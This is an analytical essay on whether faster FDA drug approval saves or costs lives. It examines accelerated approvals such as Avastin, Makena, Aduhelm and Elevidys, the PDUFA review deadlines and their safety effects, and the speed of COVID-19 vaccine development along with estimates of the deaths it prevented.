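In 2008 the FDA granted accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer to Avastin, a drug that starves tumours of their blood supply and was already on sale for other cancers. In the trial behind that decision, adding Avastin to chemotherapy delayed the cancer's growth by about five and a half months, but patients did not live significantly longer. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that four later trials failed to confirm the benefit. In late 2010 the FDA proposed to withdraw the breast cancer approval.

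The manufacturer, Genentech, appealed. After public hearings, the agency completed the withdrawal in late 2011, 11 months after proposing it. Kaltenboeck and colleagues attribute the lack of a survival benefit partly to deaths caused by the treatment. Surrogates in general can miss this kind of harm, because a scan showing that a tumour has stopped growing doesn't show what the drug is doing to the rest of the patient.

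People interviewed for one report often described the withdrawal of Avastin's approval for breast cancer as an example of the system working properly. The FDA approved a promising drug, trials tested it, and the agency withdrew the approval within four years. But during those years, women with breast cancer took a drug that had serious side effects and did not help them live longer.

Makena took much longer. The FDA approved this hormone injection in February 2011 to prevent premature birth in women who had already had a premature baby. The evidence came from one trial of 463 women, in which 37% of those who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who received a placebo. The trial used early birth as a surrogate for the baby's health.

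The confirmatory trial enrolled about 1,700 women and reported its results in 2019. This time 23% of women on the drug and 22% on the placebo gave birth before 37 weeks, and the babies were no healthier. FDA staff proposed withdrawal in October 2020. The company fought the proposal, arguing that the women in the second trial had been at lower risk, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023.

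The 30-month dispute became a well-known example of what was wrong with accelerated approval. But the wait for the trial's result was longer, taking up eight of the twelve years Makena was on sale. Although the trial had started before the approval, American women had little reason to risk getting a placebo once their doctors could prescribe the drug. Researchers had to recruit mostly in other countries, and enrolment did not finish until 2018.

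### Aduhelm and the choice of surrogate

Approving Avastin and Makena was a reasonable risk, though both drugs later failed. The FDA's decision to approve Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, in June 2021 was worse, because the agency already had the evidence on clinical outcomes that a surrogate measure is meant to replace.

Aduhelm removes amyloid plaques, clumps of protein that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its manufacturer, Biogen, stopped two large trials early because the drug seemed certain to fail. When fuller data came in, one trial suggested that a high dose slightly slowed patients' decline, and the other did not. The FDA's advisers voted against ordinary approval. The agency instead granted accelerated approval because it judged that removing plaques was reasonably likely to help patients.

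Three of the advisers resigned. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year, and Medicare broke with its usual practice by agreeing to pay for the drug only under certain conditions. A congressional investigation raised the possibility that the FDA had used accelerated approval as a workaround because the evidence was too weak for full approval. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

By the time the FDA approved Aduhelm in 2021, researchers had already measured memory and daily functioning in thousands of patients. The results conflicted, and a third trial could have settled the matter. Leqembi, a later drug that removes the same plaques, modestly slowed decline in a large trial, so plaque removal may have had some value as a surrogate. That doesn't justify approving Aduhelm, because nobody could have known it in 2021.

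The FDA has made similar choices elsewhere. Exondys 51 treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease in which boys lack a muscle protein called dystrophin. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, key FDA staff thought a drug would have to restore at least 10% of the normal level to be reasonably likely to help. Exondys 51 restored less than 1%, but the agency approved it in 2016.

### What the 2022 law changed

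Public anger over Aduhelm led Congress to pass the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA) in December 2022. Government inspectors had also found that, of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 had missed their original completion dates. FDORA lets the FDA withdraw drugs more quickly and insist that confirmatory trials start early. It also set up an FDA council to oversee accelerated approval.

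The FDA has since explained that a trial counts as under way only if the company has begun to enrol patients, has a realistic completion date and can show that it is on course to meet it. The last two conditions matter because Makena's trial would have met the first. The FDA also wants labels to describe what remains uncertain about a drug's benefit.

The results so far are encouraging. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawals of cancer uses from 1999 to 2021 and 25 since. The first contested withdrawal under the new procedure, of the blood cancer drug Pepaxto, took seven months, compared with 11 for Avastin and 30 for Makena. In an analysis they cite, the average time to withdrawal for cancer uses fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024, and the average time to full approval fell from 4.3 years to 2.3.

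It is too early to give the law much credit for this. The FDA had begun to remove failed cancer drugs before Congress acted, and one quick withdrawal proves little. Recent averages can also look better than they should, because a drug approved in 2021 that will take eight years to withdraw is not yet in the figures. Liu and colleagues found the opposite trend in conversions, with the time to full approval rising from 1.6 years to 3.6. Tibau and colleagues' findings on early trials support the reasoning behind FDORA, but nearly all the approvals they studied predate it.

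FDORA also lets the FDA be lenient. In September 2025 the agency granted accelerated approval to Forzinity, a drug for Barth syndrome, without requiring the manufacturer to start enrolling patients in its confirmatory trial until early 2026. Fewer than 150 Americans have the disease, so some flexibility was probably unavoidable. The FDA's leniency with Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, is harder to defend. Treated patients improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement, compared with 1.9 points on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA granted full approval for boys who could still walk and accelerated approval for those who could not. After several patients died of liver failure, it demanded that shipments stop, then partly reversed itself.

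Exondys 51 is still on sale without confirmatory results. In November 2025 its manufacturer, Sarepta, published trials of two similar drugs. After 96 weeks, patients taking them were not significantly better at climbing stairs than patients on placebo. Sarepta still plans to ask for full approval.

### What this means for the case for speed

The record supports the claim that speed saves lives, but most of the benefit comes from a few drugs. If the FDA had made the three best cancer approvals wait for full trials, Medicare patients would have lost two-thirds of the life-years they gained from early access. If it had instead held back only the 45 uses that failed to extend life or shortened it, patients would have lost no life-years.

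The value of strictness therefore depends on how well regulators can tell good drugs from bad ones at the start. The original trials offer some useful clues. Tibau and colleagues scored them on a standard scale of benefit to patients, and drugs with low scores took 3.8 years to reach full approval, compared with 2.4 years for the others. A regulator could reasonably ask for more evidence when the first results are weak. But most of the drugs that won full approval had started with low scores, so a firm cut-off would have delayed many of them.

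It is harder to say whether early approval did less harm than waiting would have. The Medicare estimate counts harm from side effects only where it shows up in the survival results. By the same estimate, Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion. At $150,000 per life-year, the upper end of what US analysts usually consider good value, that money could have bought 134,000 life-years through other care, compared with the 76,164 that patients gained. Medicare might not have spent the money that well, though, and lower drug prices would change the comparison even if approval were just as fast.

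The claim that people catch and correct mistakes is only partly true. Regulators and companies withdrew 30 of the 166 cancer uses, often after four years or more. Another 34 still had no verdict, and many of the "confirmed" drugs had only passed a second test on a surrogate measure. Correcting a mistake also required someone to finish a trial and an agency willing to act on a bad result. Ocaliva, a liver drug, failed its confirmatory trials in 2024 but stayed on sale until 2025, when the FDA found further safety problems.

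The benefit from a few very good drugs could outweigh the harm from such slow corrections, because each bad drug harmed only the people who took it.

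## Does faster review let more dangerous drugs through?

Makena and Aduhelm came off the market without anyone having shown that they helped patients. But a drug that works can still injure the people who take it, and a hurried regulator may miss the danger even when the company has reported it, since an application can run to 100,000 pages. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, point out that reviewers may approve a drug that is too dangerous to sell, or may approve a reasonable drug at an unsafe dose or without a warning against combining it with a certain medicine.

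### The 1992 bargain

Until 1992 the FDA had no real deadline for reviewing a new drug. Drugs approved from 1990 to 1992 spent an average of 31 months under review, and patient groups and drug companies wanted faster decisions. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), companies pay fees that fund reviewers, and in return the FDA aims to decide on nine out of ten applications by a deadline. The deadline was 6 months for priority drugs and 12 months for others, later cut to 10. For drugs approved from 1996 to 2001, the average review took less than 17 months. This average is longer than the deadlines because the FDA can respond to an application with objections, which the company then has to address.

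PDUFA did not change the standard of evidence, and it could have either improved or reduced safety. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) reports that the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, so more people were available to look for problems. But the agency also stood to lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets.

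### Counting the victims

In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated PDUFA's gains and harms. They used sales data to estimate the monetary value of earlier access, which they converted into a gain equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. To estimate the harm, they attributed to PDUFA every drug submitted in the law's first ten years and later withdrawn for safety reasons, and assumed that those drugs had helped nobody. Even with these assumptions, they estimated a loss of at most about 56,000 life-years, which they call an extreme upper bound.

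The count of victims is probably much too low, even though the assumptions about blame are extreme. It relies on voluntary reports to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. For the painkiller Vioxx, which caused heart attacks, the reports implied 1,349 deaths. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues compared patients in a Californian health plan, and estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease across the US. About 44% of such cases are fatal, so the estimate implies at least 38,000 deaths. At the 16 years per death that Philipson and colleagues assumed, Vioxx alone caused the loss of more than 600,000 life-years. A senior FDA official dismissed Graham's death estimate as the product of a mathematical model, but even a quarter of the lower figure would be well above 56,000 life-years.

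It is unclear how much of this was due to PDUFA. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 after a six-month review. Ten months later, a trial that was already under way showed more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among those taking an older painkiller. If the review had lasted 31 months, as reviews typically did before PDUFA, the FDA would have seen this result before deciding. It might still have approved Vioxx, since it responded to the trial by changing the label and leaving the drug on sale. On Graham's lower estimate, the law did more harm than good if it was responsible for at least a fifth to a half of the Vioxx deaths.

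Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, examined whether drugs with faster reviews had more reported side effects, using 310 drugs approved from 1990 to 2001. According to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, the US health research agency that funded her work, a review 10 months shorter was associated with 12% more serious reactions in the first two years on sale, and 11% more deaths. If that relationship held across the full 14-month fall in average review times, the fall would correspond to about 17% more serious reactions.

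Sicker patients are an obvious alternative explanation, because the FDA reviews drugs for serious diseases fastest, and people who take those drugs are more likely to be hospitalized or die anyway. Olson adjusted for patients' conditions, age and sex, and for how novel and widely used each drug was. This removes much of the problem, though records of a patient's condition rarely show exactly how ill the patient is. She also found that the fees made little difference once she adjusted for review speed, which is evidence against the suspicion that reviewers were lenient with companies because the companies were paying them.

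### Rushing to meet a deadline

A deadline might do harm even if the average review is long enough, because reviewers may hurry at the end. After 1992, approvals began to cluster around the deadlines. For priority drugs, Carpenter and colleagues found that the chance of approval was eight times as high in month six as in month four, then fell by more than 90% by month eight. For other drugs, approvals peaked in month 12 at first, then in month 10 after the deadline moved there.

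In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. The 2012 study repeated the test on 337 drugs. Those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a boxed warning, the most serious warning on a US label, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn for safety, about 12% of these would be.

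Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease each drug treats, whether it had priority review and how many drugs for the disease already existed. Riskier classes of drug are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. A likelier explanation is that reviewers approve straightforward drugs early and argue about doubtful ones until the deadline. The doubtful drugs would then cause more safety problems even if nobody had rushed.

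FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the findings in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argued that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious differences between drugs. When they corrected both, the link was no longer statistically significant. Safety withdrawals are so rare that moving a few drugs from one group to the other can change the result, so the figure of 6.9 deserves little weight.

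The timing of approvals within the year provides a better test. No law requires regulators to finish reviews by the end of December, but Cohen and colleagues found that 15% of US approvals and 21% of approvals in Europe and Asia came in that month, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also bunched at month-ends, before Thanksgiving in the US and before Lunar New Year in Asia, probably because reviewers want to finish pending work before these dates.

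Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported side effects than other drugs for the same kind of disease approved in the same year. The US figure alone is only borderline significant, but the pattern also appears in Europe and for month-end approvals. Drugs approved just before Thanksgiving had more reported side effects in the US but not in Europe, where it isn't a holiday.

There is no obvious reason why drugs approved in December would go to sicker patients. Cohen and colleagues also found that December drugs were no more novel than others, and that differences in market size and priority status did not explain the result. Companies were not timing weak applications for a busy period either, because drugs *due* for a decision in December were no more dangerous than others. The added danger was greatest in years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in December.

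Cohen and colleagues' estimate of the harm is much less certain than the pattern. The US and EU approve about 77 drugs each December, and each drug draws about 1,200 reports, so a 20% excess is about 18,500 reports. About 7.6% of US reports involve a death, which gives roughly 1,400 deaths a year, and other assumptions give up to 9,000. But some of those patients would have died anyway, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how many people benefited from getting the drugs sooner. They suggest holding year-end approvals for a final check in January, which would delay patients' access by only a few weeks.

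### Speed, pressure or thin evidence?

Downing and colleagues (2017) looked at speed, deadlines and early evidence together. They followed 222 new drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 and counted withdrawals, new boxed warnings and FDA safety communications. Healio (2017), a medical news site, gives the results after adjustment for the other factors in the analysis:

| Type of approval | Safety events compared with other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
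|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | 2.2 times as many | 1.15 to 4.21 |
| Approval close to a deadline | 1.9 times as many | 1.19 to 3.05 |
| Review of less than 200 days | 0.46 times as many | 0.24 to 0.87 |

Drugs with the quickest reviews had the fewest problems, which seems to contradict Olson. One possible reason is that nearly all reviews were fairly quick by 2001, so the very short ones were mostly easy cases. These figures don't show that haste makes drugs safer, but they make it hard to argue that a short review is dangerous in itself. A priority drug approved in its sixth month belongs in both the second and third rows. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.87, or slightly fewer safety events than for a drug whose longer review ended well away from a deadline.

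The result for deadlines supports Carpenter's group, though the effect is smaller. The result for accelerated approval is harder to interpret. Thinner evidence should leave more dangers undiscovered, but most of these drugs treat cancer, and cancer drugs are often toxic. The adjustments may not account for every difference between the drugs.

A broader study by Mostaghim, Gagne and Kesselheim (2017) has the same problem. It compared drugs that had used any of the FDA's fast routes with drugs that had used none. *Expedited Approval Pathways Associated With Increased Safety-Related Label Changes, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that the fast-route drugs had 38% more safety-related label changes. *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* gives the rates as 0.94 and 0.68 changes per drug per year. The 38% comes from dividing one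 average by the other, so it reflects any difference in the diseases and drugs as well as the effect of speed.

The increase was 48% for boxed warnings and statements about who should never take a drug. *Speed vs safety in the FDA's new drug approvals* (Doshi, 2017) gives the range of uncertainty as 7% to 106%. A new warning can also mean the FDA is watching a drug closely, which is partly good.

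Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval, But Not Other Expedited Programs*, a trade publication article, reports that accelerated approval was again associated with more safety changes, while the other fast routes were not. It also reports that drugs tested on fewer people generally did not produce more unexpected safety problems, which points towards the toxicity of the drugs themselves, rather than thin evidence, as the main cause. This evidence is weak, though, because drugs with small trials often treat rare diseases, and rare side effects take longer to show up when few people use a drug.

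*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) reports that of 52 new cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020, 69% later faced an FDA safety action and two came off the market for safety reasons. Without a comparison to similar cancer drugs approved in the ordinary way, nobody can tell how much of this comes from early approval.

The studies best support the idea that rushing at the end of a review does harm. The evidence that short reviews in general do harm is mixed. Approving drugs on thin evidence plausibly leads to more side effects, but this effect has been poorly measured.

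### Going faster by paying more attention

In 2012 Congress created the Breakthrough Therapy designation for drugs whose early trials suggest a substantial improvement over existing treatments. Senior FDA staff advise the drug's developer on how to run the remaining trials, including which patients to enrol and what to measure, but the legal standard for approval stays the same.

Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, studied the Breakthrough programme's effect on drugs approved from 2006 to 2018. Breakthrough drugs had more reported side effects per user than other drugs, but faster review may not be the reason, because these drugs were also more often cancer drugs and more likely to have used other fast routes. For a fairer comparison, the researchers matched 60 Breakthrough drugs with 23 similar drugs from before the programme existed. They matched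 other recent drugs with older ones in the same way, to allow for general changes over time.

Late-stage development was 23% shorter for Breakthrough drugs than for the matched drugs. That saves an estimated seven to eight months, more than the four months that priority review is meant to save. Breakthrough drugs had no more side effects per patient than the matched drugs. In a separate analysis, Stern and colleagues (2024) used comparison drugs chosen by FDA experts and estimated the time saved at 30%.

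The designation had its largest effect on inexperienced companies and led to simpler trials, which is consistent with good advice saving the time. The FDA did not review the drugs any faster, so the study did not test the effect of hurrying reviewers. It also covers only the first two to six months of sales, which is too short to detect harms such as cancer or slow heart damage. One of the four researchers works at the FDA.

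Congress gave the FDA no extra money for the programme, so senior staff had to take time for it from other work. Chandra and colleagues say that work could include generic drugs, manufacturing problems and the studies that companies must complete after approval. If older drugs received less scrutiny as a result, a comparison of new drugs would not show it.

### Elevidys

The speed of review contributed little to the deaths after treatment with Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The therapy uses a virus to carry a shortened dystrophin gene into a boy's muscles, and doctors can't remove it after the single dose. In June 2023 the FDA granted accelerated approval for boys aged four and five who could walk, because treated boys produced the shortened protein. Peter Marks, the official in charge of gene therapies, overruled staff who considered the evidence too weak. He overruled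 them again in June 2024, after the main trial failed to show a clear benefit, and extended the approval to older boys, including those who could no longer walk.

Doctors already knew that Elevidys could injure the liver. The dose rises with body weight, so teenagers receive much more of the virus than small children. Few boys who could not walk had taken part in the trials. In March 2025 the manufacturer, Sarepta, announced that a 16-year-old had died of liver failure. A 15-year-old's death followed in June. Neither boy could walk. A 51-year-old man also died of liver failure in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy for another muscle disease.

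On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments. The company refused, then agreed three days later. By the end of the month the agency had allowed treatment to resume for boys who could walk. In November 2025 it added a boxed warning about liver failure and withdrew approval for boys who could not walk, 17 months after granting it.

The FDA missed its deadline for the 2023 decision on Elevidys by more than three weeks, and its reviewers had recognised how weak the evidence was. More time with the same data would not have shown how often the treatment causes liver failure in older boys. A larger trial in those boys might have, and would also have shown whether the treatment helped them. Nobody had shown that Elevidys clearly kept boys' muscles working, though families might reasonably accept a small risk of death for a treatment that did.

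### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The FDA's recent changes affect both how long review takes and how much evidence approval requires. The voucher pilot of June 2025 aimed for reviews far shorter than PDUFA's deadlines. In November 2025, agency leaders proposed a route by which treatments tailored to a patient's own mutation could be approved on results from a handful of people if the biology is well understood. In February 2026, they announced that approval would normally require one main trial plus supporting evidence, instead of two main trials.

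The last change is smaller than it sounds, because only 50–60% of approvals rested on two or more main trials anyway, according to research cited by Chandra and colleagues. It could still reduce safety if companies respond by testing drugs on fewer people. A side effect that affects one patient in 1,000 has an 86% chance of appearing at least once among 2,000 people who take a drug in trials, but only a 63% chance among 1,000. The FDA could avoid this by asking for one large trial in place of two smaller ones.

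Staffing may matter more. PDUFA paid for extra reviewers when it set its deadlines, and the Breakthrough programme gave companies more attention from senior officials. In 2025, by contrast, the health department announced it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs while the agency was promising faster decisions. The department said the cuts would spare reviewers, but reviewers depend on colleagues who arrange inspections and advisory meetings.

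The 12 approvals under the voucher pilot do not yet show whether the FDA can decide that quickly without missing dangers. In Downing and colleagues' study, about a third of new drugs eventually had a safety event, and the first one typically came 4.2 years after approval. If the voucher drugs are similar, about four of the 12 will have one even if the reviewers did their work as well as usual. Most of those events will come to light around 2030, after the end-of-September 2027 deadline for Congress to renew PDUFA.

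## What did speed gain in the COVID-19 pandemic?

On 8 December 2020 a British hospital gave the first COVID-19 vaccination outside a clinical trial, 332 days after scientists in China published the genome of the virus. The average drug takes a little over twelve years to develop. Most of the time saved came from earlier research, overlapping work and government money, and the vaccines still went through much larger trials than most drugs do.

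### How the vaccines arrived in under a year

Scientists had done much of the work behind the COVID-19 vaccines before the pandemic began. mRNA vaccines, such as those from Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna, carry genetic instructions for one of the virus's proteins. The body's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Adenovirus vaccines, such as those from Oxford-AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, deliver their instructions inside a harmless virus. Researchers call these methods platforms because they can adapt them to a new disease by changing little more than the instructions.

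Researchers had tested both platforms on other diseases for years. They had also studied SARS and MERS, which are caused by related coronaviruses, and knew to target the spike protein on the virus's surface. Moderna designed its vaccine in 36 hours, according to *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026), a briefing from CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March 2020.

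Developers then combined trial phases or ran them at the same time, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US government's auditors. Johnson & Johnson began phase 1 on 24 July 2020 and phase 3 only 60 days later, whereas an average drug spends about five years in phases 1 and 2.

Companies also started large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked, because governments were paying. In March 2020 the US announced $456 million for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, four months before anyone had received a dose. *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, a fact sheet from the US Department of Health and Human Services, argues that running steps simultaneously raises "the financial risk, but not the product risk". That is right about manufacturing, since a company can throw away the doses if a vaccine fails.

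| | Usual practice | COVID-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Trial phases | Mostly one after another | Combined or overlapping |
| Large-scale manufacturing | After successful trials | During the trials |
| Regulators' review | After the company submits its full results | As results came in |
| Size of the main trial | 300 to 3,000 people for a typical drug | About 44,000 for Pfizer, 30,000 for Moderna |
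| Follow-up before release | Usually at least six months | About two months after the last dose |

Pfizer's main trial randomly assigned people to the vaccine or a placebo. The placebo group had 162 cases of COVID-19 and the vaccine group had eight, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases. The trial took less than four months because the virus was spreading so fast. With a rarer disease, researchers might have waited years for 170 people to fall ill.

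The last row of the table shows where regulators accepted less evidence. When they authorised the vaccines, nobody knew how long protection would last, how well it would stop people from infecting others, or how safe the vaccines were in pregnancy. Companies soon offered the vaccine to volunteers in the placebo groups, which ended the comparison that could have answered some of these questions. Withholding it from them would have been hard to justify. The same difficulty of giving people a placebo once a treatment is available had slowed Makena's confirmatory trial.

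### Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone

In the US, the vaccines reached the public through emergency use authorisation. The FDA asked vaccine developers for much more than the legal minimum, including a large trial showing at least 50% protection. It had been far less demanding with hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug.

Hydroxychloroquine blocked the virus in laboratory dishes, and a French study reported good results in 20 patients not chosen at random. On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised the drug for some hospital patients with COVID-19.

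Nine days earlier, a British trial called RECOVERY had enrolled its first patient. RECOVERY randomly assigned hospital patients to usual care, either alone or with one of several existing drugs. Its main measure was whether patients were alive after 28 days, so doctors had little paperwork and about 175 hospitals could take part. On 5 June, 78 days after the first patient joined, the organisers announced that hydroxychloroquine did not help. In the final results, 27% of the 1,561 patients who received it died within 28 days, compared with 25% of the 3,155 who received usual care. The FDA revoked the drug's authorisation on 15 June.

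The authorisation of hydroxychloroquine lasted 79 days, almost exactly as long as the RECOVERY trial took to show whether the drug worked. Even if it had worked, authorising it on weak evidence would have helped patients only about ten weeks sooner than waiting for the trial.

On 16 June RECOVERY reported that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths from 41% to 29% among patients on ventilators, and from 26% to 23% among those receiving oxygen without a ventilator. British hospitals adopted it the same day. NHS England estimated that dexamethasone had saved a million lives worldwide by March 2021. Doctors had disagreed about whether steroids would help or harm patients. The trial showed that dexamethasone helped only those who needed oxygen, and that the others may have done worse with it.

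The RECOVERY trial is strong evidence that there can be time for a randomised trial in an emergency. The FDA became stricter about vaccines, but GAO found that the FDA was not always transparent about the evidence behind its emergency authorisations of treatments.

### How many lives did the vaccines save?

The two best-known estimates of how many deaths COVID-19 vaccines prevented differ about eightfold. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates 19.8 million in one year. *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2024) estimates 2.5 million over almost four years.

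| | Watson and colleagues | Ioannidis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2020 to December 2021 | Start of vaccination to October 2024 |
| Deaths averted | 19.8 million | 2.5 million (1.4 to 4.0 million under other assumptions) |
| Doses given per death averted | About 280 | About 5,400 |
| Average deaths averted per day | About 54,000 | About 1,800 |
| Protection of unvaccinated people | Included | Left out |

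Both studies had to estimate what would have happened without vaccines. Watson and colleagues modelled the epidemic in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. For each country, they used the number of deaths to infer how many people each infected person would have infected if nobody had been immune. This number changes with lockdowns and how much people mix. They then reran the model with the same pattern of mixing but no vaccines, and the modelled deaths over the year rose from 11.6 million to 31.4 million.

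The weakness of this method is that people would have behaved differently without vaccines. Britain lifted its restrictions in 2021 because most adults had been vaccinated. In the model, Britain also lifts them without vaccines, and many people die. A real government would probably have kept some restrictions, so part of the vaccines' benefit was freedom from restrictions rather than lives saved. Watson and colleagues acknowledge this but made no adjustment for it, because nobody can say how governments would have reacted.

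Ioannidis and colleagues used multiplication instead of an epidemic model. For each age group, they multiplied the number of vaccinated people by the share who would otherwise have caught the virus, the share of infections that are fatal, and the share of deaths that vaccines prevent. For people over 70 who lived at home and were vaccinated before ever catching the virus, they assumed that 20% would have caught it before the Omicron variant arrived in late 2021, that 1.8% of those infections would have been fatal, and that vaccines prevented 75% of the deaths. That works out to 2,700 lives saved per million people vaccinated.

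Small differences in each of these numbers multiply into a large difference in the result. If 60% of the same people would have caught the virus, 3.6% of infections were fatal and vaccines prevented 90% of deaths, the result would be 19,440 deaths prevented, or about seven times as many. These numbers are invented, but Ioannidis and colleagues think that the earlier model assumed too high a death rate and too much protection from vaccines.

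Two other differences are easier to measure. Watson and colleagues based their main estimate of 19.8 million deaths prevented on excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal level, because many countries record COVID-19 deaths poorly. Using only officially reported deaths lowers the estimate to 14.4 million. The main estimate also includes deaths prevented because vaccinated people infected fewer others and hospitals were less crowded, which make up about a fifth of the total.

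The two studies disagree by even more than eightfold over the period they both cover. Ioannidis and colleagues place only about 1.1 million of their averted deaths before Omicron, an eighteenth of Watson's estimate for nearly the same months. A third estimate, described in CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months*, covers 141 countries and works out to about 10,000 deaths averted per day.

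Vaccines probably saved at least a few million lives. The lower study assumes that only 20% of people would have caught the virus before Omicron, which seems low for countries that could not have kept their restrictions for another year. Watson's estimate assumes that governments would have reopened in the middle of a deadly wave. Even by the lower study's estimate, vaccines saved 14.8 million life-years, nearly 200 times what Medicare patients gained from early access to cancer drugs. But as with the AIDS drugs, this is the value of having the vaccines at all, not of having them sooner.

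### What was a day worth?

Vaccines prevented very few deaths per day in the first weeks, when few people had received one, and a great many per day in the middle of a wave. The averages in the table therefore don't show how many more people would have died if vaccination had started a day later.

Suppose a country is about to vaccinate 10 million older people, and every vaccination happens a day late, leaving each person unprotected for one more day. If the vaccine prevents 90% of deaths and the daily risk of dying from COVID-19 is one in a million, as it might be in a quiet summer, the delay causes nine more deaths. At the height of a wave, when the risk might be 100 in a million, it causes 900. The delay may cause no more deaths if factories could not have had the doses ready sooner anyway.

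A better way to value speed is to model an earlier start. In *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) modelled vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, 100 days after the genome was published and 232 days sooner than it did. They estimate that this would have prevented another 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021, or about 36,000 for each day gained. If governments had also lifted restrictions sooner, the earlier start would have prevented 5.8 million deaths instead, and the average country would have had 70 fewer days of restrictions.

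Lower-middle-income countries would have gained the most, with 4.8 million fewer deaths, against 1.3 million fewer in rich countries. India, for example, had vaccinated few people before its deadly wave in the spring of 2021. Adding more factories and stronger health systems would have brought the total to 11 million deaths prevented.

Barnsley and several of his colleagues also worked on the 2022 study and used a version of the same model. If that model exaggerates the benefit of vaccines eightfold, the earlier start might have saved closer to one million lives. CEPI, which campaigns for faster vaccines, paid for the research. Still, Barnsley and colleagues value the life-years gained at $14 trillion. Even a twentieth of that would be about seven times the $99 billion that the World Health Organization estimates was spent on vaccination in 2021.

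### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 CEPI proposed that the world should be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new threat, and the G7 governments endorsed the goal. This goal, the 100 Days Mission, now covers tests and treatments too. *Pandemic preparedness and response*, a survey of experts, cites a model in which the chance of another pandemic as bad as COVID-19 in the next ten years is 27.5%, falling to 8.1% if effective vaccines are ready within 100 days. That would cut the hazard rate by about three-quarters.

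This seems optimistic, because by 20 April 2020 the world had already recorded more than two million cases of COVID-19. In *The 100 Days Mission*, an article from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski points out that even in Barnsley's scenario over six million people would have died in the first two years. A vaccine also has no effect until people receive it. *From Product Availability to Population Protection*, a 2026 paper on Sierra Leone, notes that the mission's authors accept that a second 100 days must follow for manufacturing and distribution.

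Fast vaccine development faced a real test in 2026, when Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of Ebola with no approved vaccine, began spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The World Health Organization declared an emergency on 17 May. Within 100 days of the declaration, two vaccines designed for the virus had reached phase 1 trials. The first of them did not enter a trial of whether it prevents the disease until 30 November, 197 days after the declaration. By then the country had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

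The long delays arose outside the laboratory. Once the Serum Institute of India had the materials, it produced doses for trials in two weeks. But nobody had substantial data on how the fast platforms performed against this virus, and CEPI describes delays in moving survivors' blood samples across borders while institutions negotiated agreements. Governments and researchers could have settled these matters before the outbreak. In January, IPPS, the secretariat that monitors the mission, had already warned in *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) that the 100-day target was out of reach in many areas and that funding was falling.

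### Clots and heart inflammation

The most serious harm from the adenovirus vaccines was a rare combination of blood clots and a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. Britain began using AstraZeneca's adenovirus vaccine on 4 January 2021. Several European countries paused it in March after reports of unusual clots, and on 7 April the European Medicines Agency listed the clots as a very rare side effect. Britain had by then found about four cases per million doses. It later found about 15 per million first doses, nearly a fifth of them fatal. The rate rose partly because doctors had learned what to look for.

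Younger adults had a higher risk of clots from the AstraZeneca vaccine and a lower risk of dying from COVID-19, so Britain offered other vaccines to people under 30, and a month later to people under 40. Denmark stopped using it altogether. The US paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine on 13 April, six weeks after its launch, after six clotting cases among nearly seven million recipients. It lifted the pause ten days later with a new warning, and in 2022 restricted the vaccine to people who could not or would not take another.

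A slower trial would probably have missed the clots. Among 20,000 vaccinated volunteers, a side effect that affects 15 people in a million has a 26% chance of appearing at least once. Following the volunteers for years would not have helped, because the clots usually appear within a month. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, researchers would have had to vaccinate about 200,000 people.

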